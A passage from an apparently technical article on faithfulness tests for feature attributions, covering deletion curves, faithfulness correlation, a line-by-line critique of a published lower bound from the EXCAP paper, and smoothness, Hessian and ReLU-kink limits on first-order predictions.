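| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

Features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness, while features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency. The sums would all be 20 if the deletions had separate effects, so the features in this model interact strongly. Disagreement between the two tests is therefore a sign that features interact, at least when both tests use the same replacement values and select the same number of features.

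### The whole deletion curve

A deletion curve repeats the top-k test for every k from 1 to n. To add up the excess drops along the curve, let w list the number of steps each feature spends deleted, from n for the top-ranked feature down to 1 for the last. Then

sum of excess drops along the curve = n·Cov(w, c)

In the example w = (4, 3, 2, 1). The products with c add up to 12 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 16. The control's drops add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the total excess is 6. The individual steps confirm it:

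| Features deleted | Drop | Control's drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For the credit applicant, the total is 80 points for method A and −70 for method B. Each curve has five points, so dividing by five gives 16 and −14. These are the differences between the methods' average drops, 46 and 16, and the random order's average drop of 30.

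Ranking by c gives the largest total, by the rearrangement inequality that Picard and colleagues used for linear models. If a feature sits immediately above one with a larger effect, swapping the two raises the total by the difference between their effects. In the example, the attribution already ranks the features by c, so 6 is the maximum, and the reverse order gives −6.

Ranking by c also gives the largest excess at every step of the curve, because the best k features to delete are the k with the largest effects. As k increases, the best set gains features and never loses any. Møller and colleagues call this property monotonicity and note that it holds when features contribute additively. If features interact, the best pair may not include the best single feature, and then no ranking can be best at every step.

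Under the same assumption, an insertion curve gives no new information, because restoring a set of features to a blank input raises the output by exactly as much as deleting them from the original lowers it. The two curves therefore have the same excess at each k. In a real network they can differ, and since both use the same ranking, the difference comes from the remainder or from different replacement values.

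### When the scores' covariance also predicts top-k deletion

Ordinary deletion tests give the covariance of c with 1_S or w, and neither is the covariance with the scores themselves. To connect them, fit a straight line through the features, with the score aᵢ on the horizontal axis and the effect cᵢ on the vertical:

cᵢ = α + β·aᵢ + eᵢ, with slope β = Cov(a, c)/Var(a)

Here eᵢ is the distance of feature i above or below the line. Now take the covariance of each side with 1_S. The constant α contributes nothing. If the eᵢ of the deleted features average to zero, they contribute nothing either, which leaves

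top-k excess drop = n·Cov(a, c)·Cov(1_S, a)/Var(a)

The top k features have above-average scores unless all scores are equal or the tester deletes everything, so the last two factors are positive. The excess therefore has the same sign as Cov(a, c) and is proportional to it for a given attribution and k.

The condition means that c is, on average, a linear function of a. This is plausible for an input with thousands of features whose scores are the true effects plus well-behaved noise. It fails badly if the attribution discards signs, because the highest scores then include features with strongly negative effects. The condition is also demanding when there are few features. If no two scores are equal, it holds at every k only if every feature lies exactly on the line.

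The running example only roughly meets the condition. The slope is 0.2/0.0225 = 8.9, and the formula predicts excess drops of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.3 for one, two and three deletions. The true value is 2 in each case. With scores of (0.4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1), which are linear in c, the predictions would be exact.

A weaker connection needs no straight line at all. Write E_k for the top-k excess drop and a₍ₖ₎ for the k-th highest score. Any score equals the lowest score plus all the gaps between neighboring scores that lie below it, and the gap between a₍ₖ₎ and a₍ₖ₊₁₎ lies below exactly the top k features. The whole attribution is therefore a constant plus the sum of each gap times the matching list 1_S. Taking the covariance with c gives

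n·Cov(a, c) = Σ (a₍ₖ₎ − a₍ₖ₊₁₎)·E_k, for k from 1 to n − 1

In the example, the gaps are 0.3, 0 and 0.1, and every excess is 2, so the sum is 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, which equals 4 × 0.2.

To succeed in a deletion test, the scores must agree with an effect computed from the gradient. Because the gaps are never negative, if the features with the top scores beat the random control at every k, the scores must have a positive covariance with displacement times gradient, unless they are all equal. When deletion lowers every feature by the same amount, the scores must also have a positive covariance with the gradient itself.

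The converse is weaker. A positive covariance guarantees a positive excess at some k, but not necessarily at the k used in the test. Wang and colleagues' inequality concerns a single deletion of the top-scored entries, so a positive covariance alone does not guarantee it.

### Faithfulness correlation

Another family of tests deletes many random sets of features and checks whether the attribution predicts how much the model's output drops each time. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, draw random subsets of k features, with k fixed. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores and measure the drop in output when they replace those features with baseline values. The faithfulness correlation is the correlation between these sums and drops across the subsets.

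With two deletions the example has six possible subsets.

| Deleted features | Sum of scores | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.94, which is also the correlation between a and c over the four individual features. These two correlations are equal for any attribution and any subset size from 1 to n − 1, if the remainder is zero.

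To see why, first subtract the average from every score and every effect. Each subset has k features, so this shifts all the sums by the same amount and leaves the correlation alone. Write ãᵢ and c̃ᵢ for the centered values. The covariance between the two sums is the expected value of their product, which contains two kinds of terms:

- A term ãᵢc̃ᵢ pairs a feature with itself. It appears when the subset contains feature i, which has probability k/n.
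- A term ãᵢc̃ⱼ pairs two different features. It appears when the subset contains both, which has probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

Because the centered scores add up to zero, all the terms for different features together add up to −Σãᵢc̃ᵢ. Combining the two kinds gives

Cov(sum of scores, drop) = [k(n − k)/(n − 1)]·Cov(a, c)

By the same argument, with a or c in both places, the variance of the summed scores and the variance of the drops have the same factor in front, so it cancels in the correlation. For pairs in the example, the factor is 4/3, and the covariance in the table is 0.27, or 4/3 of 0.2.

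Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling only some of the subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. Sampling is unnecessary for a model with a negligible remainder, because deleting each feature alone takes n runs of the model and gives the exact answer for every subset size. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* uses this one-feature version.

Ancona and colleagues plotted the same correlation against the number of deleted features, from one to about 80% of the input. The result implies that with no remainder, each curve in such a plot would be flat, apart from sampling noise, at the correlation between the method's scores and c. A slope larger than this noise therefore shows that first-order effects don't fully explain the drops.

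A correlation of 1 over subsets of one size doesn't show that drops are proportional to summed scores, as Bhatt and colleagues think they should be. In the example, scores of (5, 3, 3, 1) correlate perfectly with the effects because each score is the effect plus 2, but they include a positive score for a feature whose deletion raises the output.

Fixing the subset size does the same job here as the random control does in a deletion curve. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, restate the faithfulness correlation over all subsets of every size, which changes what it measures. Larger subsets tend to have both larger summed scores and larger drops, whatever the quality of the attribution. If each feature has an even chance of being in the subset, the Pearson correlation with the signed drop becomes

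Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²)

This is the cosine similarity of a and c, computed without subtracting averages. It is 0.89 for the attribution in the example. The reversed attribution, whose correlation is −0.94 at any fixed size, has a cosine similarity of +0.10. An attribution that gives every feature the same score has 0.58, even though it contains no information about which features matter. Its correlation at a fixed size is undefined because the summed scores never vary.

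### Tests of score values and tests of rankings

Guo and colleagues sort ten faithfulness tests into two groups. Four, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity (the squared-error test of Yeh and colleagues), use the values of the scores. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the ranking. Three attributions with the same ranking show how much this difference matters, even without a remainder. The effects are still (3, 1, 1, −1).

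| Attribution | Excess, random deletion (k = 1) | Excess, top one | Excess, whole curve | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1) | 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 0.94 |
| (0.9, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 1.76 | 2 | 6 | 0.83 |

The ranking tests don't distinguish the three attributions. The two tests that use values do, but they rank them in opposite orders. Random deletion favors the attribution that concentrates its scores on the best feature, because its excess is a covariance, which grows with the spread of the scores. Correlation divides by that spread, so it favors the attribution whose scores are closest to a straight-line function of c. A high covariance on its own is therefore poor evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Soft comprehensiveness has the same weakness, since to first order it also rises with the covariance.

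The deletion curve avoids this problem. When there are no ties, w always contains the numbers from 1 to n, so it has the same spread for every attribution. For a given input, Cov(w, c) and the correlation of w with c therefore rank attributions in the same order.

Guo and colleagues argue that an attribution can be the best on both correlation tests and ranking tests. Suppose its summed scores correlate as strongly as possible with the effects of deletion for every collection of feature sets. Then for any two sets, deleting the one with the larger summed score must have at least as large an effect, or different scores would do better on that pair. The top k features have the largest summed score of any k features, so deleting them has the largest effect. The ranking is therefore the best on the deletion test, and similar reasoning applies to the other ranking tests.

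The argument assumes that such an attribution exists. When the remainder is zero, c is one, provided negative scores are allowed. Guo and colleagues restrict scores to between 0 and 1, and under that restriction no such attribution exists in the example. Deleting features 1 and 4 together lowers the output by less than deleting feature 1 alone, so feature 4 would need a negative score.

When features interact, there may be no candidate of any sign. In the four-feature model from *Navigating Disagreement*, deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The scores would have to follow that order, so features 1 and 2 would have a larger summed score than features 3 and 4. But deleting features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, more than the 14 from deleting features 1 and 2 together.

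## The published lower bound and where its proof fails

Wang and colleagues published their version of this relation in December 2025, in the paper that introduced EXCAP, a neural network that classifies or forecasts long time series and scores its own inputs. They compare the drop with the covariance between the scores and the bare gradient. Their inequality omits the displacement, the random control and a separate term for the remainder. A linear model with four features shows that it is false, but much of the idea behind it holds in a corrected form.

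### The proposition

An input to EXCAP consists of N signals at T points in time, so it has n = N × T features. The scores a lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The tester picks a small deletion ratio ρ and masks that fraction of the features, starting from the highest score, which turns x into x_ρ. Proposition 2 assumes that f is differentiable and locally L-smooth, meaning that near x its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The conclusion is

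𝔼[f(x) − f(x_ρ)] ≥ κ·Cov(a, g)

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value and κ is a positive number that depends on the size of the perturbation and the smoothness of f. Wang and colleagues give no formula for κ. But whatever its value, a positive covariance makes the right side positive, so the proposition implies that the output must fall whenever the covariance is positive. One case with a positive covariance and no fall would refute it.

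The proposition doesn't specify what the covariance is taken over. The natural reading is the features of a single input, since that is what the proof concerns. Taking it over many inputs doesn't help, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. The gradient's covariance with any attribution would then be zero, and the proposition would imply that deleting the top features of any attribution, however bad, never raises the output on average.

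### The proof sketch, line by line

In the notation used so far, the sketch has three steps:

1. By a first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢΔxᵢ.
2. Masking sets Δxᵢ = −mᵢxᵢ, where mᵢ is 1 for the top-scored features and 0 for the rest.
3. Averaging over random masks, given the scores, yields 𝔼[Δf] ≈ −𝔼[Σ gᵢmᵢxᵢ] = κ·Cov(a, g) "after normalization". Smoothness bounds the higher-order terms.

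The first two steps are fine if the replacement value is zero. All the trouble is in the third.

The proof contains a sign error, which is easy to fix. In the first two steps, Δf is the change in the output, so the drop is −Δf. If the last equality were right, the drop would be −κ·Cov(a, g), and closer agreement with the gradient would make the drop smaller. If Wang and colleagues meant Δf to be the drop, the minus sign in front of the sum is wrong instead. Either way, the correct first-order drop is +Σ gᵢmᵢxᵢ.

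The input x is harder to recover. It appears in the sum but not in the covariance, and no normalization can remove it because it differs from feature to feature. Omitting it matters a great deal for time series, which often take both positive and negative values, because the gradient alone can then give the wrong sign for an effect. The earlier function f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (−1, 1) is a counterexample. With scores of (0.9, 0.1), the covariance with the gradient is 0.2, but deleting x₁, the top-scoring feature, raises the output by 2.

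The expectation is a separate problem. The scores determine which features are in the top fraction (unless there are ties), so there is only one mask to average over. The average is then the sum Σ gᵢmᵢxᵢ, which contains the mask's ones and zeros but not the scores. The scores would appear if the masks were random. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a time-series explainer with random masks, drawing one at each step that selects each feature with a probability equal to its score. But Proposition 2 is explicitly about masking the top fraction.

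Suppose we grant random masks, with feature i deleted with probability k·aᵢ, and restore the input by using cᵢ = xᵢgᵢ. By the identity in the previous section, the expected first-order drop is then k·n·Cov(a, c) + k·c̄. Wang and colleagues omit the second term, which the random control would subtract. The lower bound survives this omission if the average effect c̄ is positive or zero, so the proposition's "at least" could be kept in that case. But it fails when c̄ is negative. For example, with effects of (−1, −3) and scores of (0.6, 0.4), the covariance is 0.1, but deleting one feature chosen with probability equal to its score raises the output by 1.8 on average.

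Negative averages are plausible in practice. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier may learn to associate a value such as zero with one class. Zeroing the important features of an input from that class can then strengthen the prediction, even if the attribution is correct.

Smoothness limits the size of the remaining, higher-order terms, but this limit is subtracted from the first-order drop, whereas κ multiplies the covariance. If the first-order drop is small, the higher-order terms can outweigh it. An example is f = x₁² − 1.9x₁ at (1, 1), with a second feature that the model ignores and scores of (1, 0). The gradient is (0.1, 0) and the covariance is 0.025. To first order, deleting the top feature should lower the output by 0.1, but it raises the output by 0.9. A small ρ doesn't rule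 this out, because ρ limits how many features the tester deletes, not how far each one moves.

### A counterexample with no curvature

One might hope that the proposition holds for simple models and fails only when curvature or negative inputs get in the way. It doesn't. Take

f = 3x₂ + x₃ at x = (1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value

The model is linear, so the remainder is zero. Every input is 1, so the first-order effects equal the gradient and the missing factor x makes no difference.

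| Feature | Score a | Gradient g | a minus its average | g minus its average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 | −1 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.25, so the covariance is 0.0625. The attribution is mostly sensible, but it gives the highest score to a feature that the model ignores. Deleting that feature doesn't change the model's output, so the proposition would require 0 ≥ κ × 0.0625, which no positive κ satisfies.

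The counterexample also works when we delete less than a quarter of the features. We can replace each feature with 100 copies that have the same weight and a hundredth of the score. The covariance is still positive, and the model ignores all of the top 100 of the 400 features, so deleting the top 1% or 5% still doesn't change its output.

The covariance does correctly predict the excess drop, 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, when the tester deletes one feature at random with probability proportional to its score.

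### A corrected statement

The repair is to take the identities of the previous section and add the remainder back. For random masks with deletion probabilities k·aᵢ, this gives

expected excess drop ≥ k·n·Cov(a, c) − r

Here r is a bound on how far the average remainder can differ between this deletion and the random control. For the deletion that Wang and colleagues describe, in which the tester removes the k features with the highest scores, the list 1_S of ones and zeros has to replace the scores:

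top-k excess drop ≥ n·Cov(1_S, c) − r

In the counterexample, r is zero and the right side is −1, which is correct because deleting the ignored feature causes a smaller drop than the average of 1.

If deletion lowers every feature by the same amount δ, then c is δ times the gradient, and the bound for random deletion becomes k·n·δ·Cov(a, g) − r. The covariance is now with the gradient alone, and κ is k·n·δ, which depends on the size of the perturbation, as Wang and colleagues say it should. Their inequality is therefore close to a true one when the masks and the control are random, the displacements are equal and the remainder is negligible.

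Even a correct lower bound on the drop wouldn't support their conclusion that a faithful explanation must be positively correlated with the gradient. At best, it would show that a positive covariance leads to a drop, and they need the converse. For the same f, scores of (0.3, 0.05, 0.35, 0.3) have a covariance of −0.125 with the gradient, but deleting the top feature still lowers the output by 1, which is consistent with their inequality.

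The converse does hold in the form derived earlier, for an attribution that passes the test at every k instead of just one. If its excess drop is larger than the remainder can explain at each k from 1 to n − 1, its scores must covary positively with displacement times gradient. So part of the original idea seems right, since an attribution that consistently beats random deletion in small steps must agree with the model's local behavior.

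### The masking experiment

Wang and colleagues present their masking results as consistent with the proposition. They used four classification datasets: Wafer (sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing), UWave (gestures), Epilepsy (brain recordings with and without seizures) and MITECG (heart rhythms). They trained each model, set the 15% of inputs with the highest scores to zero, and measured how much accuracy the model lost, averaging over five runs.

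They measured accuracy by AUROC and AUPRC. For two classes, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a seizure, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC summarizes the trade-off between finding all the positive cases and avoiding false alarms. The table gives the percentage fall in AUROC for EXCAP and some of its rivals, including TimeX++, an explainer that learns which parts of a series preserve a classifier's prediction.

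| Inputs masked by | Wafer | UWave | Epilepsy | MITECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXCAP | 13.35 | 10.30 | 63.53 | 23.13 |
| TimeX++ | 10.26 | 3.40 | 2.98 | 2.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 9.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 4.59 |

According to the text, EXCAP "consistently shows the largest AUROC and AUPRC degradation across all four datasets". On Wafer, though, integrated gradients reduced AUROC more than EXCAP did, while EXCAP reduced AUPRC more (27.76% against 17.04%).

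Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The table lists an absolute figure of 0.3800 next to the 63.53% for Epilepsy. Most rows make sense only if that column gives the fall in AUROC, but a fall of 0.38 from EXCAP's unmasked score of 0.9916 is 38%. According to the caption, the column gives the score after masking, which would make the fall 62%. The absolute fall for random masking is 0.0189, which can't be 1.10% of a score that never exceeds 1. Wang and colleagues probably swapped the random and SHAP entries in one of the columns. The standard deviations for EXCAP and three other methods are also identical on Epilepsy and Wafer to four decimal places. EXCAP leads by a wide margin on Epilepsy under any of these readings, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

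### Why the results don't test the proposition

The proposition relates a drop to a covariance, and Wang and colleagues report no covariance. To measure it, they would have needed to compute the gradient of EXCAP's output at each input and compare it with the scores. The closest method in the table is integrated gradients, which multiplies displacement by an average gradient. It had the best AUROC result on Wafer but did worse than random masking on Epilepsy, so the table gives little support for the gradient. The deletions are also too large for a first-order argument to be reliable. If the masked values are typical in size, zeroing 15% of the series moves the input by √0.15, or 39%, of its distance from an all-zero series.

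AUROC also differs from the output f because it depends on how the model ranks many inputs against each other. If masking halved f, the predicted probability of a seizure, for every recording, AUROC wouldn't change. If a model gave every seizure 0.51 and every other recording 0.49, lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.02 would take AUROC from 1 to 0. Ma and colleagues measured the change in predicted probabilities as well as AUROC, which is closer to the quantity in the proposition. For one series, they deleted the top half of the features chosen by each of three explainers. The model's confidence fell by 0.001, 0.514 and 0.740, although each selection was enough to preserve the prediction when kept on its own.

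The comparison between methods has a further flaw, because Wang and colleagues masked each model according to its own explanation. EXCAP is a classifier as well as an explainer, so a large fall may mean that its scores are good or that the classifier is fragile. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how misleading this can be with two linear models at x = (1, 1, 1, 1):

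- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both f₁ and f₂ output 1 and get a perfect attribution, but the average drop along the deletion curve is 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂, because f₂ relies mostly on one feature. The covariance between the perfect attribution and the effects is 0.0125 for f₁ and 0.0725 for f₂. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues tried every deletion order and found that the best score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They advise against comparing raw scores even between two copies of a model trained from different random seeds.

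Wang and colleagues say that their 15% setting follows earlier work, including *TimeX++* (2024), but the tests there kept one classifier fixed. The main test deleted the *lowest*-ranked features to check that accuracy held up, and a separate test deleted the top 10%. When the top 10% were replaced with zero on an Epilepsy dataset of brain recordings, TimeX++ lowered AUROC to 0.355, compared with 0.94 for random deletion. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures. In the EXCAP table, the same method deletes more of the input but lowers AUROC by only 2.98%. The classifier and data preparation may account for the gap, but an explainer's result doesn't carry over from one setup to another.

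Replacing the same features with their average instead of zero left AUROC at 0.845. The 0.355 obtained with zeros is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the zeros did more than remove information and led the classifier to rank seizures below other recordings. Baer and colleagues found related effects on four time-series datasets, including Wafer, where deletion tests could work well for one class and barely work for another. Picard and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs. Their classifier confidently recognized categories in most of the images made up entirely of replacement values. Comparing different masks on the same model avoids some of these problems. On Epilepsy, Wang and colleagues found that masking EXCAP's high-scoring regions hurt accuracy much more than masking its low-scoring ones. This is reasonable evidence that the scores carry information about the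 model, but not that they agree with its gradient.

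## Smoothness bounds and higher-order terms

The corrected inequality subtracts a number r for the remainder. To give r a value, we need a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

### A bound on the remainder

A function f is L-smooth in a region if, for any two points y and z in it,

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ L·‖y − z‖

where ∇f is the gradient and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. A linear function has L = 0. The function x², whose gradient is 2x, has L = 2.

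To bound the remainder, go back to the tester who slides the features in S toward their replacement values at a steady pace. Let d_S be the list of displacements, with zeros for the features outside S. After a fraction t of the slide, the input has moved a distance of t·‖d_S‖, so the gradient has changed by at most L·t·‖d_S‖. The output falls at a rate of displacement times gradient, so this rate is within L·t·‖d_S‖² of its starting value, Σcᵢ. Over the whole slide t averages ½, which gives

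|R(S)| ≤ (L/2)·‖d_S‖² = (L/2)·Σ_{i∈S} dᵢ²

For f = x₁x₂ at (3, 2), L is 1, and the bound for deleting both features is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The actual remainder is −6.

L has to hold along the whole segment from x to x_S. Wang and colleagues assume smoothness only near x, which isn't enough if the deletion moves the input outside that region. Suppose a classifier passes one feature through the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a tester deletes the feature by moving it from 10 to 0. The probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.5. At x = 10 the curve is almost flat, so the first-order effect is only 0.0005, and the gradient is changing at a rate of 0.000045. Using that rate as L would limit the remainder to 0.0023, but the remainder is actually about 0.4995, over 200 times larger. The gradient's fastest rate of change on the segment is 0.096, which gives a valid but loose bound of 4.8. The tester could avoid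 the problem here by recording the score that goes into the sigmoid, since that score is just x.

The bound also supplies r. In the worst case, the remainders of the deletion and of the random control err in opposite directions, so r is the sum of their two bounds. If deletion lowers every feature by the same amount δ and removes k features on average, r is L·k·δ², and the corrected inequality for random masks becomes

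expected excess drop ≥ k·δ·[n·Cov(a, g) − L·δ]

A positive covariance with the gradient therefore guarantees an excess drop as long as δ is less than n·Cov(a, g)/L.

### The break-even step

Moving the features only a fraction t of the way multiplies the predicted drop by t and the bound on the remainder by t². The drop is then at least t·Σcᵢ − (L/2)·t²·Σdᵢ², which is positive if

t < 2·Σcᵢ / (L·Σdᵢ²), with both sums over S

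Beyond this point the output may still fall, but smoothness no longer guarantees it. In the earlier example f = x₁² − 1.9x₁ at x₁ = 1, the predicted drop is 0.1 and L is 2, so the break-even step is a tenth of the way to zero. The formula is exact here. The actual drop is 0.1t − t², which peaks at 0.0025 when t = 0.05, returns to zero at t = 0.1 and reaches −0.9 at full deletion.

Testers often delete only a small share of the features, but this can still move the input a long way. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels has 150,528 entries, and 15% of them is about 22,600. Suppose the entries are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and deletion sets them to 0. If the squared displacements of the deleted entries average 1, they sum to about 22,600, and the input moves a distance of about 150. Even if the first-order estimate of the drop in output is 10, which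 would be large for most classifiers' scores, the bound guarantees that full deletion lowers the output only if L is below 20/22,600, or about 0.0009.

With L = 1, the guarantee would cover only the first 0.09% of the move. One standard deviation in ImageNet photographs is roughly 57 of the 256 brightness levels, so each entry could change by about a twentieth of one level.

Deleting fewer entries can help because the top-ranked entries may have larger effects than the others. It can also reduce L, which only has to cover the features that change. But if the predicted drop is spread evenly and L stays the same, deleting a hundredth as many entries divides both sums by 100 and leaves the break-even step unchanged.

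### Curvature and interactions

The bound assumes the worst possible direction. For a particular set of features, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives an estimate:

R(S) ≈ −½·d_S′H_SS d_S = −½·Σ_{i∈S} hᵢᵢdᵢ² − Σ_{i<j} hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, and H_SS keeps only the rows and columns for S. The last sum runs over pairs of features in S. The hᵢᵢ terms come from the output's curvature in one feature, so they matter even when the tester deletes that feature alone. The hᵢⱼ terms come from interactions between two features and appear only when the tester deletes both features.

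The Hessian of a photograph classifier has about 23 billion entries, but the tester can get the second-order term for S from a single product, H times d_S. Standard software can compute this product in about the time of a few passes through the network, without computing every entry of H.

Redundant features make the interactions especially important. Take

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value

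The output is 1 if either feature is present and 0 if neither is. A sentiment classifier might treat the words "superb" and "wonderful" in the same review this way. With both present, both gradients are zero, because the slope in each feature is one minus the value of the other. Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the output by 1, and all of that drop is remainder. The second-order term equals the remainder, since h₁₂ is −1. L is 1, so the bound is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The remainder equals this bound in size, so no tighter bound can hold for every function with the same L.

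A minor third feature can make the first-order ranking worse than chance. If we add 0.1x₃ to the function, with x₃ = 1, the first-order effects become (0, 0, 0.1).

| Order of deletion | Output at start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (highest first-order effect first) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random (average) | 1.1 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

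Over the whole curve, the total excess drop is −0.23 for the first-order ranking and +0.57 for the second ranking. An attribution of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) would produce the second ranking, even though its covariance with the first-order effects is negative.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds curvature to attributions for language models because a partial derivative can be zero while a finite change in the same input still changes the output. To score a token, HETA measures how much the model's prediction changes when that token alone is masked, and adds a curvature term. It then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much attention flows from the token to the predicted word.

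However, their curvature term uses only second derivatives within the numbers that represent a single token, so it leaves out the terms that pair one token with another. If x₁ and x₂ in the redundancy example were tokens, both would have zero curvature of their own, and masking either one alone would change nothing. Both would score zero, as they do with the plain gradient. The term also discards signs, so it doesn't distinguish curvature that adds to a drop from curvature that reduces it.

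### Taylor interactions

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) compares attribution methods by how they handle single-feature terms and interactions. Gradient × input keeps only the first-order terms. Occlusion of one feature adds that feature's own higher-order terms but has no rule for dividing interactions between features. Integrated gradients includes the interactions and, at second order, divides each one equally between the two features.

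They also tested whether the second-order terms help, using small convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured performance by infidelity, the squared-error test of Yeh and colleagues, for which lower is better. Adding the second-order terms reduced average infidelity by 44%, from 0.48 to 0.27, on a network with sigmoid activations, but by only 11%, from 0.84 to 0.75, on one with softplus activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

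Even the second-order expansion had a large error for the sigmoid CNN, averaging 42% of the actual change in output. The average error was 8.4% for a three-layer network without convolutions and necessarily zero for a second-degree polynomial. The digit images have only 784 pixels, and there is no obvious reason to expect a better fit on a large photograph classifier.

A later paper expands the function around the replacement values instead of the original input. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the running example is a classifier that recognizes a study room:

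f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. Deleting any one of the three removes the whole interaction.

This explains the remainder for functions like this one, in which no variable is raised to a power. The first-order effects at the original input are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, which add up to 9. But deleting all three objects lowers the output by only 5. The sum counts the interaction three times, once for each object, although it can disappear only once, so the remainder is −4. The same overcounting occurs in the redundancy example, but with a negative interaction. Its function is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with independent effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1. The first-order sum counts the −1 twice and so predicts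 no drop.

Methods can divide interaction terms between features in different ways. For a term such as x₁³x₂, Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that integrated gradients gives three quarters to x₁, in proportion to the powers, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Neither rule can make the drop from deleting every set equal the sum of that set's scores. In the redundancy example, no two scores fit all three deletions. Both methods give each feature ½, which adds up correctly to 1 for the pair but is wrong for each feature alone. Scores of zero would fit the single deletions but not the pair.

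### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many image classifiers, including ResNets, have no finite L because they use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), whose slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Two points on opposite sides of zero can be arbitrarily close together, but their slopes still differ by 1, so no fixed multiple of the distance between them limits the change in slope.

A ReLU network is linear between these kinks, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, as *SmoothHess* (2023) points out. A second-order correction at the original input is therefore zero, however large the remainder is. For example, a two-layer ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂), which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses to show how explanations can change abruptly. At (1, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first-order estimate is that deleting x₁ lowers the output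 by 1. The output actually falls by only 0.01, because x₂ is then the maximum. Swapping the two values moves the entire first-order effect to x₂.

For a step too small to reach a kink, the first-order prediction is exact. A larger step can cross thousands of kinks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) deals with a similar problem, for gradients with respect to a network's weights, by allowing the gradient to change by L times the distance plus a constant C. If we allow the same for the input gradient, the derivation above gives

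|R(S)| ≤ (L/2)·‖d_S‖² + C·‖d_S‖

The new term shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the first-order effect does, so smaller steps give no guarantee unless the predicted drop for full deletion already exceeds C·‖d_S‖.

A common remedy is to replace the ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which rounds off the kink and approaches the ReLU as β grows. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) does this in a trained network so that its second-order method can detect interactions. In the example of the maximum, β = 10 changes the gradient to about (0.52, 0.48), which is more sensible for two nearly equal features. But this gradient still predicts a drop of 0.52 for deleting x₁, while the actual drop is 0.07 for the smoothed function and 0.01 for the original.

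Smoothing makes L finite, but L can still be large. The second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) bounds the Hessian of a fully connected network. The bound grows with this peak and with the sizes of the weights in every layer, so it goes to infinity as β rises and softplus approaches the ReLU.

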